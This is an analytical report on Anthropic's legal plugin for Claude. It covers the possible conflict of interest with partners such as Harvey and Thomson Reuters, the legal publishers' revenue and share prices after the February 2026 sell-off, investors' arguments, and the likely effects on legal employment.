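On the left, α is how much an application's quality depends on the AI model, m is the developer's profit margin on its application, s is that application's market share and r is each competitor's share. On the right, p is what a competitor pays for access to the model, ρ is the chance that the competitor uses the model, η is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality the competitor gets now. The temptation is greatest when the developer's own application is profitable and competitors cannot easily stop using the model.

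Suppose a legal start-up pays Anthropic $20 million a year, and slowing the start-up's service would earn Anthropic an extra $5 million a year in profit from its own legal tools. If there were a 10% chance of the start-up moving to OpenAI, Anthropic's expected loss would be $2 million a year in fees, so slowing the service would be profitable. At a 50% chance, the expected loss would be $10 million, which is more than the extra profit. The break-even point is 25%, ignoring the savings from serving one fewer customer.

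Most of the legal companies discussed here could stop using Anthropic's models fairly easily. Harvey offers its customers several models, and LexisNexis has offered Claude alongside OpenAI's models. Besanson's model assumes only one AI developer, so it probably overstates the danger in a market where four developers compete for legal work. Thomson Reuters may find it harder to switch now that it has rebuilt CoCounsel with Anthropic's toolkit.

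Besanson rated Anthropic's incentive to favor its own products as low in the consumer market but higher in programming tools, where Claude Code competes with products that run on Claude. The paper came out in April, and a month later Claude for Legal put Anthropic in a similar position in law. The ratings compare incentives under stated assumptions and are not evidence that Anthropic has treated any competitor unfairly.

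There is good evidence that Anthropic competes with its partners. DeFelice called the overlap between Claude's legal plugins and products built on Claude "obvious", and the October tools increased it. Mark Pike, a lawyer at Anthropic, described the relationship as "a better together story" and said other companies would benefit from building on Claude. Both can be right. Adding a feature that a partner already sells is ordinary competition, which is different from giving that partner worse service.

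Claude's choice of tool is one place where favoritism would be hard to notice. Thomson Reuters tells lawyers to mention CoCounsel explicitly when they want Claude to use it, and suggests a standing instruction to use it for all legal requests. Otherwise, Claude may answer the question itself. That could just be the quickest way to help, but it also means a lawyer who pays for both products may use CoCounsel less.

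Access to new models is easier to check. In April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 widely but restricted a second model, Claude Mythos Preview, to participants in the Project Glasswing program. A developer can have good safety reasons for such a restriction, but the conflict of interest would be serious if Anthropic's own legal tools ran on a model that Harvey and Thomson Reuters could not use.

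Anthropic faces a similar risk from Microsoft. Claude can edit contracts in Word, but Microsoft owns Word and now sells its own contract review tool there. By October, more than 1,800 people had tried an early version of the tool and kept about 70% of its suggested edits.

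## Have the established companies lost customers or revenue since?

The three legal publishers have not lost revenue since February, and none has reported a broad loss of customers. Up to September 2026, their sales grew about as fast as before the sell-off, or slightly faster. Eight months of results can rule out a sudden, large loss of customers, but a gradual one might not show yet because most of the publishers' revenue comes from subscriptions, many of which customers signed before the plugin existed.

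These three companies are a better test of investors' fears in February than LSEG, Experian, Pearson or Sage, because the plugin does none of the work those four charge for.

### Growth before and after February

The table compares underlying revenue growth, which Thomson Reuters and Wolters Kluwer call organic growth. RELX's and Wolters Kluwer's figures cover the first nine months of each year, and Thomson Reuters' cover the third quarter. RELX's 2025 figures come from RTTNews' *RELX Reaffirms FY Outlook*, and its 2026 figures come from Koopman's *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (2026). The other figures come from the companies' own reports (Thomson Reuters, Thomson Reuters (2026), Wolters Kluwer (2025) and Wolters Kluwer (2026)).

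| Company or division | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RELX, whole company | 7% | 7% |
| RELX, legal division | 9% | 10% |
| Thomson Reuters, whole company | 7% | 10% |
| Thomson Reuters, three largest divisions | 9% | 10% |
| Thomson Reuters, legal division | 9% | 9% |
| Wolters Kluwer, whole company | 6% | 6% |

The biggest change in the table, Thomson Reuters' rise from 7% to 10%, is partly an accounting effect. On 1 October the company sold 51% of its print business, which was shrinking. The 2026 figure excludes print, which the 2025 figure includes. Growth in the three largest divisions, which don't include print, is a fairer comparison, and it rose by only one percentage point.

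The print sale also explains an apparent improvement in the forecast. trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026) reported in November that the company had raised its growth target for the year from about 8% to 8.5–9%. Gary Bischoping, the finance director, had said in August that selling print would add 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points to organic growth, according to LSEG StreetEvents' *Q2 2026 Thomson Reuters Corp Earnings Call* (2026), which alone would raise 8% to about 8.7%. The company left the forecast for its three largest divisions unchanged in November.

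In August, Thomson Reuters slightly raised its forecast for the whole company from 7.5–8% to about 8%, and its forecast for its three largest divisions from about 9.5% to 9.5–10%.

Falling print sales also explain most of the slowdown at Wolters Kluwer. Its organic growth fell from 6% in 2025 to 5% in the first quarter of 2026, but print took 1.3 percentage points off growth that quarter, compared with 0.5 points in 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Without print, growth would have slowed only from about 6.5% to 6.3%. Recurring revenue, mainly subscriptions, grew 7% in both periods.

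### RELX's results

RELX's legal division, LexisNexis, is the best evidence against the fear behind February's fall in shares. Its growth rose to 10% in the first half of 2026, the fastest in its history according to Legal IT Insider's *LexisNexis posts fastest growth in its history, powered by AI products*, and was still 10% after nine months. Its underlying operating profit rose 13% in the first half. Growth in the scientific division also rose, from 5% to 6%, while the risk division kept growing at 8%. In Quilter's *Relx brushes off 'SaaSpocalypse' with good first half as derating looks overdone* (2026), the analyst Matt Dorset pointed out that the two divisions whose growth increased were the ones investors had thought most at risk from AI.

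The growth was smaller in pounds. LexisNexis's revenue rose 6.6% in the first half, from £900 million to £959 million. RELX's total revenue rose only 2.7%, slightly less than analysts had expected, according to AJ Bell's *Relx eyes year of strong growth as half-year profit and sales climb*.

In RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), a transcript of its call with analysts, Nick Luff explained that underlying growth was 7%. Declining print sales, the timing of exhibitions and small changes in what the company owns reduced this to 5%, and the stronger pound reduced it further to about 3%. None of these factors has much to do with AI, except perhaps the decline in print.

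RELX kept its full-year forecast in April, July and October, but the forecast is too vague to rule out a slowdown in its legal business. RELX forecasts "strong" growth in legal revenue, and Luff told analysts that the company calls growth of 6% or more strong. The legal division's growth could therefore fall from 10% to 6% without RELX having to change its forecast.

### What does the 90% figure mean?

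Erik Engstrom said in July that about 90% of the value of LexisNexis's new sales came from its AI platform, Lexis+ with Protégé. This does not prove that AI is bringing in customers.

New sales are contracts signed in the period, excluding renewals. Engstrom said they were a small part of revenue and might not be a big indicator of growth over the next twelve months. He considered them a better sign of long-term momentum.

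The 90% is also a proportion, so it doesn't measure how much LexisNexis sold. If the company sold $100 million of new contracts one year and $50 million the next, the AI platform could account for 90% in both. And when a company makes the AI version its standard product, nearly every new sale counts as an AI sale, including sales to lawyers who mainly want the database of cases.

RELX has not said how much of its growth comes from existing customers moving to a more expensive product. Nick Dempsey, an analyst at Barclays, asked how much came from customers upgrading to the AI platform and how much from customers who already had it and were buying more. Engstrom did not give a split, but said the platform made up about three quarters of the value of renewals.

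The three-quarters figure matters more than the 90% because renewals are a much larger part of the business. It suggests that many existing subscribers have already moved to the AI platform. Suppose the AI version costs 25% more and a fifth of subscribers move to it each year. Upgrades would add five percentage points to annual growth for five years, and would then stop adding to it because every subscriber would have upgraded.

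Engstrom argued that the upgrade is only a beginning. He compared it to the move from printed books to electronic databases, which RELX had to complete before it could sell customers analytical tools. Adam Berlin of Goldman Sachs then asked for a recent example of something customers paid for on top of the upgrade. Luff named Lex Machina, which uses past cases to help lawyers judge whether to take a case and how long it might last. But he described it as integrated into the platform, and did not say what it cost or how much revenue it had added.

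Some of RELX's other evidence is more encouraging. Engstrom said that the number of institutions using the platform was probably growing slightly faster than before, that the number of users was growing faster than the number of institutions, and that use was growing faster still. The company gave no numbers, but lawyers who use a product more are less likely to cancel it.

Thomson Reuters publishes the share of its annual contract value that comes from products with generative AI features, which rose from 28% at the end of 2025 to 30% in March and 32% in June. This share includes existing contracts as well as new ones, so it is a better guide than RELX's 90% to how far AI has spread through the business. But like RELX's figure, it can rise without the company gaining a customer, for example when a law firm moves from ordinary Westlaw to Westlaw Advantage.

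### Are there signs of trouble?

#### Slower subscriptions at Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters' recurring revenue grew 8% in the third quarter, down from 9% in the second. Total growth held up because revenue from transactions, where customers pay per use or purchase, rose 23%. Transactions make up only 12% of the company's revenue but produced about a quarter of its growth. Some recur every year, mainly in tax products, but they are less secure than subscriptions.

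Growth in the legal division also slowed, from 10% in the second quarter to 9% in the third. Bischoping had warned in August that sales to government customers would grow more slowly because some second-quarter transactions would not recur. A one-point change in rounded figures is also too small to prove much.

Revenue at Thomson Reuters' news agency, Reuters, also grew, by 12% in the third quarter, which trend.at attributed to AI developers paying to train their models on Reuters news.

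#### Cancellations by government customers

Thomson Reuters lost some business before the plugin came out. In November 2025 it reported that several US federal agencies had cancelled or downgraded their subscriptions, and it lowered its growth forecast for that year. It also reported slightly weaker bookings in its Corporates division, which serves in-house legal teams, which it blamed on a reorganization of its sales staff.

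Thomson Reuters' sales to governments were still weak in early 2026, growing only 1% in the first quarter and 5% in the second. The company calculated that, excluding government customers, its legal division's growth rose from 9% at the end of 2025 to 11% in the first quarter. If lawyers had been replacing Westlaw with Claude, law firms' spending should have weakened too.

The Corporates division's customers are closer to the ones Anthropic wanted, and the division grew 10% in the third quarter. But it also sells a lot of tax and compliance software, and some of its fastest growth in the second quarter came from Pagero, which handles electronic invoices. The division could therefore have lost in-house legal customers and still grown.

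#### Costs and layoffs

AI could hurt the publishers' profits even if they kept every customer, because running language models costs money and the companies have to keep improving their products. So far the effect is small at RELX, where Luff said tokens made up less than 1% of total costs. The company's operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating profit, rose by 0.7 points to 35.5% in the first half. He credited some of the improvement to RELX's own use of AI.

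Thomson Reuters' results were less clear. Its operating profit fell 22% in the third quarter, mostly because the same quarter a year earlier included a one-off gain from selling its remaining stake in another business. Adjusted EBITDA, the company's preferred measure of profit, leaves out such gains. It rose 10% but slipped from 35.8% to 35.5% of revenue.

Layoffs could explain that slip. In August the company expected to spend $19 million on severance in the quarter, about 1% of revenue. It also expected the job cuts and automation to save about $40 million in the fourth quarter. The cuts began before the plugin was released, with another $19 million spent on severance at the end of 2025. They are therefore not evidence that Anthropic took its business.

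Adjusted EBITDA also leaves out part of the cost of AI. If Thomson Reuters spends $50 million building software and writes off the cost over five years, that takes $10 million a year off operating profit but nothing off adjusted EBITDA. The company reported higher software write-offs and higher capital expenditure in the third quarter.

Wolters Kluwer is also spending more on its products. Quartr's *Wolters Kluwer (WKL) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that the company expected spending on product development to rise to 12–13% of revenue, with most of the increase in the second half, and restructuring to cost €20 million. The company kept its group-wide forecast despite the extra spending.

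#### Prices and short contracts

Neither RELX nor Thomson Reuters reported having to cut prices. Thomson Reuters includes AI in a more expensive version of its products, and Bischoping said the extra charge comfortably covered the growing cost of the models. The company was considering charging partly by use, possibly from early 2027.

The market for AI assistants is less settled. Steve Hasker said that law firms and some in-house teams had been testing several tools at once, on trials or one-year agreements. Customers on one-year contracts can leave much sooner than those on three-year contracts, so losses would probably appear first in assistants such as CoCounsel.

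But Thomson Reuters doesn't report those products separately. When an analyst asked how much of the legal division's growth came from research and how much from workflow tools, Hasker said the company did not have the figures ready and that the two were becoming harder to separate. Growth in Westlaw revenue could therefore hide a decline in revenue from workflow tools.

#### Growth that goes to someone else

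A publisher can also miss out on new business without losing any customers. In July Will Packer of BNP Paribas told RELX that the legal AI start-ups Harvey and Legora had more than $400 million of annual recurring revenue between them, and asked for comparable figures for RELX's own workflow products. Engstrom gave none, but said the American market for legal information was worth about $5 billion, while the market for legal software was about $25 billion and might reach $75–100 billion within ten years.

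RELX expects to capture some of that growth but does not plan to compete directly with software companies for it. RELX's revenue could keep rising at its present rate even if Anthropic and Harvey took most of the new spending, but investors who had expected RELX to share fully in that growth would still have been right to lower their forecasts.

### How long would a loss take to appear?

Most of the publishers' revenue comes from customers who cannot leave immediately. Subscriptions make up 85% of RELX's legal revenue, and Thomson Reuters is trying to sign more of its customers to multi-year contracts.

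A publisher with $900 million of annual subscriptions, all on three-year contracts that expire at an even rate, would have $300 million of them up for renewal each year. If a tenth of those customers left, it would lose $30 million of annual subscriptions but only about $15 million of revenue in the first year, because customers would keep paying until their contracts expired, on average halfway through the year.

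The table covers this publisher for three years. The last column shows its revenue growth, assuming price rises, upgrades and new customers would otherwise have produced growth of 10%.

| Year | Subscriptions at year end | Revenue in the year | Change in revenue | Growth including other sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the losses | $900m | $900m | – | 10% |
| 1 | $870m | $885m | −1.7% | 8.2% |
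| 2 | $840m | $855m | −3.4% | 6.3% |
| 3 | $810m | $825m | −3.5% | 6.1% |

The damage is larger in the second and third years than in the first, but growth never falls below 6%. By RELX's definition, this publisher could therefore call its growth strong in all three years while losing a tenth of its customers.

The effect on results up to September 2026 would be smaller still. If customers had started leaving at the start of February, contracts worth $200 million would have expired by the end of September, and customers would have dropped subscriptions worth $20 million a year. Revenue for the first nine months would be about $6.7 million, or 1%, lower. If customers had waited until June, after Anthropic released the larger Claude for Legal, the reduction would be about 0.25%, too small to notice in rounded growth figures.

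LexisNexis could therefore have grown 10% despite a loss of this size, as long as upgrades by other customers made up for it. A mass departure is much harder to reconcile with that growth. If half of the customers whose contracts expired from February onwards had left, nine-month growth would have been about five points lower, and upgrades would have had to make up the difference for RELX to report 10%. The real contracts vary in length and size, but nothing in the results suggests losses on that scale.

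### Which figures would show harm first?

The renewal rate changes fastest, because it covers only customers who have just had to decide whether to renew. In the example, it would drop by ten percentage points in the first month, while the year's revenue would fall by only 1.7%. RELX described its legal renewals as "strong" in July but gave no rate. Thomson Reuters' rate was 92% in 2025, and the 2026 rate will be one of the more useful numbers in its next annual report.

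A publisher that reports only net retention could lose a tenth of its customers and still report a rate above 100%, because net retention includes the extra revenue from customers who upgrade. Suppose 100 law firms each pay $10,000 a year. Ten leave, and the other 90 move to an AI version that costs 12% more. The publisher's revenue rises from $1 million to $1,008,000. Its net retention is 100.8%, but its gross retention, which ignores upgrades, is 90%.

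New bookings, the value of contracts signed in a period, are another early sign. They would show whether lawyers are choosing a competitor for work they haven't paid a publisher to do before. RELX has described new sales as strong all year, but the value of those sales would be more useful than the AI platform's share. A fall in bookings for CoCounsel or Protégé would matter most because those products compete directly with Claude.

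Renewal terms can weaken before the renewal rate falls. A one-year renewal counts the same as a three-year renewal, but it lets the firm leave two years sooner. Discounts do not lower the renewal rate either, but if all customers paid the same, a 10% discount for every firm would reduce the publisher's revenue as much as losing one firm in ten. Falling prices would also be a sign that customers had found a credible alternative, even if they preferred to stay with Westlaw or LexisNexis.

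## Were European investors right to see a chance to buy?

An investor who bought RELX shares at the close on 3 February had gained about 46% by 4 December. One who bought Experian had gained 27%, while London's FTSE 100 index rose by less than 10%. The investors who saw a chance to buy have so far been right about these two companies. Most of the gains came after September, though, and they don't show that AI has stopped threatening either company.

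### The case for buying

In February many European fund managers and analysts argued that investors had sold sound companies along with threatened ones. Michael Field, Morningstar's chief European market strategist, wrote in *European Software Stocks* that he expected software companies to survive because they spread development costs over hundreds or thousands of customers, so it makes little sense for each customer to build its own software. That argument is stronger for SAP's software, which runs a company's accounts and supply chain, than for contract-review software, where a legal team can start from Anthropic's free files.

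Field thought the shares could recover within 12 to 18 months. He and analysts at Bank of America named RELX, SAP and Sage among the potential winners.

Graeme Clark, a fund manager at Janus Henderson, wrote the day after the fall that sentiment was moving prices more than companies' results were. In Janus Henderson's *Quick View* (2026), he argued that few companies would risk replacing their core business systems with programs written by AI. He also thought that software companies that charge per user could charge for AI agents too. If a customer with 100 users at $50 a month cut them to 60 and added ten agents, the software company would have to charge $200 a month for each agent to keep the same revenue, and the customer might refuse to pay it.

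Clark admitted that he had not expected software shares to fall so much. He had looked to invest in chips, infrastructure and platforms before software, so he was not mainly defending shares he already held.

The Belgian asset manager DPAM made a similar case at the end of January, after results from SAP and Microsoft had disappointed investors but before the plugin affected prices. DPAM's *What does the software sell-off really tell us?* estimates that index funds, hedge funds and private investors account for about two thirds of trading, and argues that they tend to follow the trend, which leaves few buyers when prices drop. DPAM expected simple, single-purpose programs to be easy to copy, but thought companies would keep the systems that hold their most important records. It had invested in some of the kinds of software it was defending.

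SKAGEN Global, a Norwegian fund, made the most direct bet on the legal publishers. It already owned shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters and bought more of both after the fall, which made RELX its second-largest holding. Storebrand Asset Management's *SKAGEN Global* (2026) justifies the purchases on the grounds that AI developers would have to pay for specialist data, that people would still want a human to answer for important decisions, and that confidentiality rules prevented many professionals from using general AI tools.

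SKAGEN also estimated that its ten largest holdings, taken together, had "over 60% upside". The estimate was not specific to RELX, and SKAGEN set no date for the gain. The fund's managers had their own money in it, which gave them a reason to choose carefully but also to hope that other investors would agree with them.

Alex Wright, who manages the investment trust Fidelity Special Values, told MoneyWeek that markets had not offered so many opportunities since the Covid-19 pandemic. But the shares he recommended in MoneyWeek's *AI disruption* were in recruitment agencies, such as Hays, and wealth managers, such as St James's Place. He thought even a modest increase in competition could justify a large fall in an expensive share, and many software shares were still expensive.

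Wright preferred cheap shares because their buyers depend less on profits in the distant future. St James's Place cost less than 14 times its annual profit, so if profits stayed flat it would earn more than 71% of its share price within ten years. On the same assumption, Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce software company that cost more than 80 times its profit, would earn less than 12.5%. RELX, at its 3 February closing price of 2,214p, cost about 20 times its 2025 profit and would earn about half its price.

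### Why did the question look different in Europe?

Europe has few large technology companies. Cingari put the value of its software sector at about €300 billion in February, including about €200 billion for SAP. Anthropic was worth roughly as much as the whole sector at its February valuation of $380 billion. Investors who bought a fund of European software shares were therefore putting most of their money into SAP. If SAP fell 15% and every other company's shares stayed the same, the sector would fall about 10%.

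Shares in smaller companies had fallen further. Sidetrade, a French company whose software helps businesses collect payments, had lost nearly half its value since the start of the year. Lime Technologies, a Swedish maker of customer management software, had lost almost 38%. These companies have fewer customers and products than SAP, so it is harder to argue that investors were wrong to sell them.

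Information companies matter more in Europe than their size in the world economy suggests. RELX is among the largest companies on the London market, and Wolters Kluwer is one of the leading shares in Amsterdam. A British or Dutch fund manager who expected AI to damage specialist publishers had to decide what to do about these two companies, even with no interest in software.

According to Storebrand Asset Management, investors had also put more money into Europe and less into the United States since April 2025, when the American government announced its tariffs. Field leaned towards European shares because their market had more momentum. SKAGEN, which had about two thirds of its holdings in the United States, instead expected money to return there once uncertainty faded.

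These investors expected established companies to add AI to their products, which a company like RELX can do with American models. None of them presented the sell-off as an opening for Europe's own AI developers. The recovery they hoped for would have helped European shareholders without making Europe less dependent on Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The case against buying

Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, warned of "long-term downside risk" and compared software with newspapers and tobacco, two industries that had underestimated lasting changes in their markets. The newspaper comparison is more worrying for a publisher, because newspaper shares often looked cheap relative to their latest profits while readers and advertisers were leaving.

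Suppose one share in a company costs $1,000, and the company will earn $100 per share next year and pay all of it to shareholders. The share looks cheap at ten times profit. If profits then fall 10% a year, the investor receives about $410 in dividends over five years. The share still looks cheap at ten times the next year's profit, but that profit is now only $59, so the share is worth about $590. The dividends and the share together are worth $1,000, which is what the investor paid, so the investor has earned nothing in five years.

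SKAGEN's argument leaves out this possibility. SKAGEN wrote that price-to-profit ratios "are like springs" and usually rebound after a fall, provided that profits keep growing. DPAM supported its case with three earlier recoveries: chipmakers after the DeepSeek scare, Alphabet after early 2025 and Meta after 2022. It did not include newspapers, whose shares also fell to low prices but did not recover.

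The economist Ed Yardeni thought software shares had become more attractive, but warned that profit forecasts might not yet reflect the slowdown the companies faced. If a share costs 15 times next year's expected profit and the company earns a quarter less than expected, the buyer has paid 20 times actual profit.

Gordon Shannon and George Curtis, partners at the investment firm Vontobel, expected investors to become more selective. They thought AI would do most harm to companies whose customers could leave easily, especially those selling generic software for repetitive processes. Their view fits much of the case for buying, since DPAM also expected simple products to suffer. The two sides disagreed mainly about which companies AI would hurt most.

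### What happened to the shares?

The table shows share prices for three of the companies. The early December prices for RELX and Experian come from Investing.com's *Relx PLC (REL)*, and the one for London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) comes from its *Transaction in Own Shares*. The autumn prices come from Google Finance for RELX, Experian's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026) and LSEG's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026). Experian's autumn price and both of LSEG's prices are the averages the companies paid to buy back their own shares.

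| | RELX | Experian | LSEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 2,585p | 2,740p | – |
| 3 February | 2,214p | 2,555p | – |
| Late September or early October | 2,520p | 2,467p | 8,270p |
| Early December | 3,241p | 3,247p | about 10,520p |
| Change since 3 February | +46% | +27% | – |
| Change since the autumn | +29% | +32% | +27% |

The FTSE 100 was above 10,000 points on 3 February. It closed at 10,976 on 4 December, according to ABC Bourse's *Royaume-Uni* (2026), so it gained less than 10%. RELX beat it by at least 36 percentage points and Experian by at least 17. These figures exclude dividends, which would add about three points to RELX's return but would also raise the index's.

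Even an investor who held RELX from 2 February through the sell-off was up 25% by December, though the shares were still about 23% below their February 2025 peak.

Investors who bought after the fall needed patience. RELX's shares fell as low as 1,991p, 10% below their close on 3 February. By 5 June they had recovered to 2,609p, slightly above their price before the plugin sell-off, according to Google Finance. They then fell 11% in 17 days, to 2,328p on 22 June, according to the Indian edition of Investing.com's *Relx PLC (REL)* (2026). Someone who had bought at the 3 February close was then up only 5%. Experian's shares were still below their February close on 5 October.

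RELX also bought 431,217 of its own shares on 4 February, according to its *Transactions in own shares* (2026). EconoTimes' *RELX Completes 2026 Buyback After Repurchasing 87.9 Million Shares* (2026) reports that the company spent £2.25 billion on buybacks over the year, an average of about 2,560p per share. At the December price, those shares would have cost about £600 million more. SKAGEN had read such purchases as a sign of managers' confidence, although companies also buy back shares when prices are high.

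RELX and Experian are favorable examples because both own records that a general AI model cannot reproduce. Their gains are weak evidence of whether it was profitable to buy Sage or SAP, which sell software, or Pearson, whose courses are easier to replace. Wolters Kluwer is more like RELX, but its sales grew more slowly and it was spending more on its products.

### Why did the shares rise in the autumn?

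About 70% of RELX's gain since 3 February came after 2 October. The company reported no new profit figures in that time, so its profit over the latest 12 reported months stayed at £1.25 per share. Investors were paying about 20 times that profit in early October and 26 times in December. The autumn rise, like the February fall, therefore came from a change in what investors expected.

Some of that change may have come from RELX's sales, which were still growing at the same rate in October. But Experian and LSEG rose by similar percentages over roughly the same period, which suggests a common cause.

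One possible explanation is growing doubt about AI developers. Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October and lost more than 40% by 20 November, while RELX's rose. RELX's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026) shows that the company was already paying an average of about 2,930p for its shares between 19 and 21 October, and between 3,058p and 3,095p by the start of December.

The pattern was especially clear on 4 December, when news of OpenAI's flat revenue hit technology shares. Nvidia fell 7.8%, while RELX and the advertising group WPP each rose 4.6% and Experian rose 3.5%. Investors had sold shares in all three British companies in February because AI seemed likely to hurt their business. trend's *Euro-Stoxx-50 schließt mit Minus 0,3 Prozent* (2026) reported that technology shares were again among the losers in Europe that day. Business Quarter's *FTSE 100 breaks historic 11,000-point barrier* (2026)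 attributed London's record to investors looking for alternatives to technology.

If this is right, the February buyers made money partly for a reason few of them had given. SKAGEN and DPAM had expected AI to strengthen established companies, but the shares rose fastest when investors began to doubt that AI developers would earn enough.

A rising market and lower interest rates also helped. The FTSE 100 rose about 6% in the ten trading days to 4 December, though Experian rose 15% from the average price of 2,829p shown for 20 November in its *Transaction in Own Shares*. The yield on ten-year British government bonds fell 0.08 percentage points on 4 December. If investors lowered the return they demand from 9% to 8.92%, a company with 6% expected growth would become 2.7% more valuable, which could account for more than half of RELX's rise that day.

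### What do analysts think of RELX now?

Most analysts still recommend buying RELX, but they expect much smaller gains than they did in February. Of the 17 that Investing.com counts, 14 rate the shares a buy, two a hold and one a sell. Their 12-month price targets range from 2,400p to 5,070p and average 3,521p, 8.6% above the price on 4 December.

The table shows six recent opinions. Bernstein's comes from *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft Relx auf 'Outperform'* (2026) and the others from Investing.com.

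| Firm | Date | Rating | Target | Compared with 3,241p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 26 October | Buy | 3,780p | +17% |
| Citi | 20 October | Hold | 3,125p | −4% |
| Bernstein | October | Outperform | 3,450p | +6% |
| Kepler Cheuvreux | 1 October | Buy | 3,035p | −6% |
| TD Cowen | 10 September | Buy | 3,500p | +8% |
| Deutsche Bank | 24 July | Buy | 3,100p | −4% |

Kepler Cheuvreux and Deutsche Bank rate the shares a buy even though the price has passed their targets, presumably because they set those targets before the autumn rise. Citi raised its target from 2,870p in October but lowered its rating to hold. The shares were already close to the new target, which left little room for further gain.

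Analysts' record on RELX is mixed. In June their average target was 3,245p, and the shares reached almost exactly that price within six months. But most had long recommended the shares. UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* shows a buy rating on every date listed from January 2023 to February 2026. When UBS set a target of 4,600p in January 2025, the shares cost 3,965p. An investor who bought then had lost 48% by 12 February 2026 and was still down 18% in December.

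On 12 February UBS cut its target price for RELX shares from 4,570p to 3,600p, which was still 75% above the market price. UBS had a business relationship with RELX, carrying out some of the company's share purchases.

### How much can one such period prove?

Investors who bought RELX and Experian shares on 3 February and held them until December made money, but February's sellers may still have been right about the companies' long-term profits. December's share prices reflect only what investors expected those profits to be, and these expectations could change again as quickly as they did in February.

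The result depends heavily on the dates chosen. RELX looked like a good purchase on 5 June, a mediocre one on 22 June and an excellent one in December, although its reported profits had not changed between the two June dates.

The three shares also rose together, so they amount to little more than one test. Suppose that buying after a scare like this one beats the market by ten percentage points a year on average, but individual results typically differ from that average by 25 points. Investors would need about 24 unrelated episodes to tell that advantage from luck with the usual 95% confidence, and the February sell-off is only one episode.

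## What does the automation of routine legal work mean for lawyers' jobs?

The automation of routine legal work has not so far reduced the total number of legal jobs in the United States. Junior lawyers have more reason to worry than experienced ones, because they do much of the work that Claude can now make a first attempt at. The largest American law firms have hired fewer graduates, but they began cutting back before the legal plugin came out, and AI is only one possible cause.

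### Which tasks does the plugin affect?

The plugin does parts of several jobs. Anthropic's product page, *Legal*, says the plugin is for commercial and product lawyers, privacy and compliance staff, and litigation support teams. The table shows who usually does the work and what they still have to do after Claude's first pass.

| Task | Who usually does it | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|
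| First review of a contract | Junior in-house lawyers, contract managers, outside law firms | Deciding what to concede, negotiating |
| Sorting NDAs | Paralegals, contract managers, outsourcing companies | Handling the exceptions, signing |
| Standard replies | Paralegals, junior lawyers | Unusual or disputed requests |
| Briefings | Junior lawyers, outside law firms | Checking the law, advising on what to do |

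Claude can suggest a fallback position, but someone at the company has to decide whether the deal is worth the risk. Claude also does not argue in court and is not accountable to clients for bad advice.

Paralegals, who support lawyers but are not licensed to practice, do some tasks that are more exposed to automation than others. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, they research law, draft documents and keep files in order. AI can help with all three. They also call witnesses, file papers with courts and handle exhibits at trials, which are less exposed tasks.

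### Example: a team of ten

Suppose ten in-house lawyers each work 1,800 hours a year and spend 30% of that time reviewing routine contracts, a total of 5,400 hours. If Claude halves that total, counting the time lawyers spend checking its work, the team saves 2,700 hours a year, the working time of one and a half lawyers.

If the company has no other legal work for its ten lawyers, it now needs only 8.5. It could get close to that without dismissals by not replacing the next lawyer who leaves. But the saving may not be spread evenly. If three junior lawyers do all the routine reviews, the company needs only half of their time, so a 15% saving across the team is a 50% saving in the junior lawyers' time.

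Faster review may also lead the company to check contracts that nobody read before. If 5,400 hours used to cover 1,800 contracts at three hours each and now cover 3,600, the company has to review twice as many contracts to keep all ten lawyers busy. Some of the new contracts will also need negotiating. If a tenth of the extra 1,800 take five hours each to negotiate, that adds 900 hours, and the company needs 10.5 lawyers.

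Or the company could use the 2,700 hours for work it had been sending to a law firm. If the firm charges $600 an hour, the company would save $1.62 million a year. All ten in-house lawyers would keep their jobs, but the law firm would lose enough work to occupy one and a half lawyers.

| What the company does with the time | In-house lawyers needed | Change at law firms | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
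| Nothing extra | 8.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Reviews 900 more contracts | 9.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Reviews 1,800 more contracts | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews 1,800 more and negotiates 180 of them | 10.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Takes back 2,700 hours of outside work | 10 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If Claude also halved the time needed for the outside work, the team could take back 5,400 hours of it, and the law firm would lose three lawyers' worth of work.

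Whether taking work back makes sense depends on how much of it there is. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, give a formula for the smallest yearly amount of work that is worth doing in-house:

minimum amount = fixed yearly cost / (outside price − in-house cost)

A company that does legal work in-house has a fixed cost for keeping up the necessary knowledge and supervising the work. If that cost is $90,000 a year, a law firm charges $600 an hour and an in-house lawyer costs $150 an hour, the company needs at least 200 hours of that kind of work a year to break even. If AI halves the fixed cost, 100 hours is enough. But law firms can use AI too. If the firm also cuts its price to $375 an hour, the minimum goes back to 200 hours, and the company has no more reason than before to bring the work in-house.

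### Has legal employment fallen?

Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* reports that American legal services employed 1,245,200 people in July 2026, 21,700 (1.8%) more than a year earlier. The wider job market was weak that year. Legal employment fell by 700 jobs in March, less than 0.1%, according to ABA Journal's *Job growth in legal industry slows for first time since 2024*.

The July figure is preliminary and does not separate lawyers from paralegals and secretaries. It also leaves out in-house lawyers, for whom Anthropic wrote the plugin, because the statistics count a bank's lawyer, for example, as a bank employee. Companies could therefore have cut their legal departments without affecting the figure.

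Zhang and colleagues used census data to measure the share of lawyers at private companies and law firms who work outside the legal industry. It rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, then barely changed, reaching 29.0% in 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire more in-house lawyers. Companies were therefore not hiring lawyers to bring legal work in-house on a large scale in the first two years after ChatGPT. The figures would not show whether existing teams were doing more work with AI, and the data end more than a year before the plugin came out. The three researchers work for micro1, which publishes tests of legal AI, but the employment figures do not depend on those tests.

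The outlook for paralegals is weaker than for legal occupations as a whole. In August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of paralegals would barely grow, from 376,200 in 2024 to 376,800 in 2034, partly because AI would make them more productive. It still expected about 39,300 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. In August 2026 the bureau projected that legal occupations as a group would grow about as fast as the average occupation until 2035.

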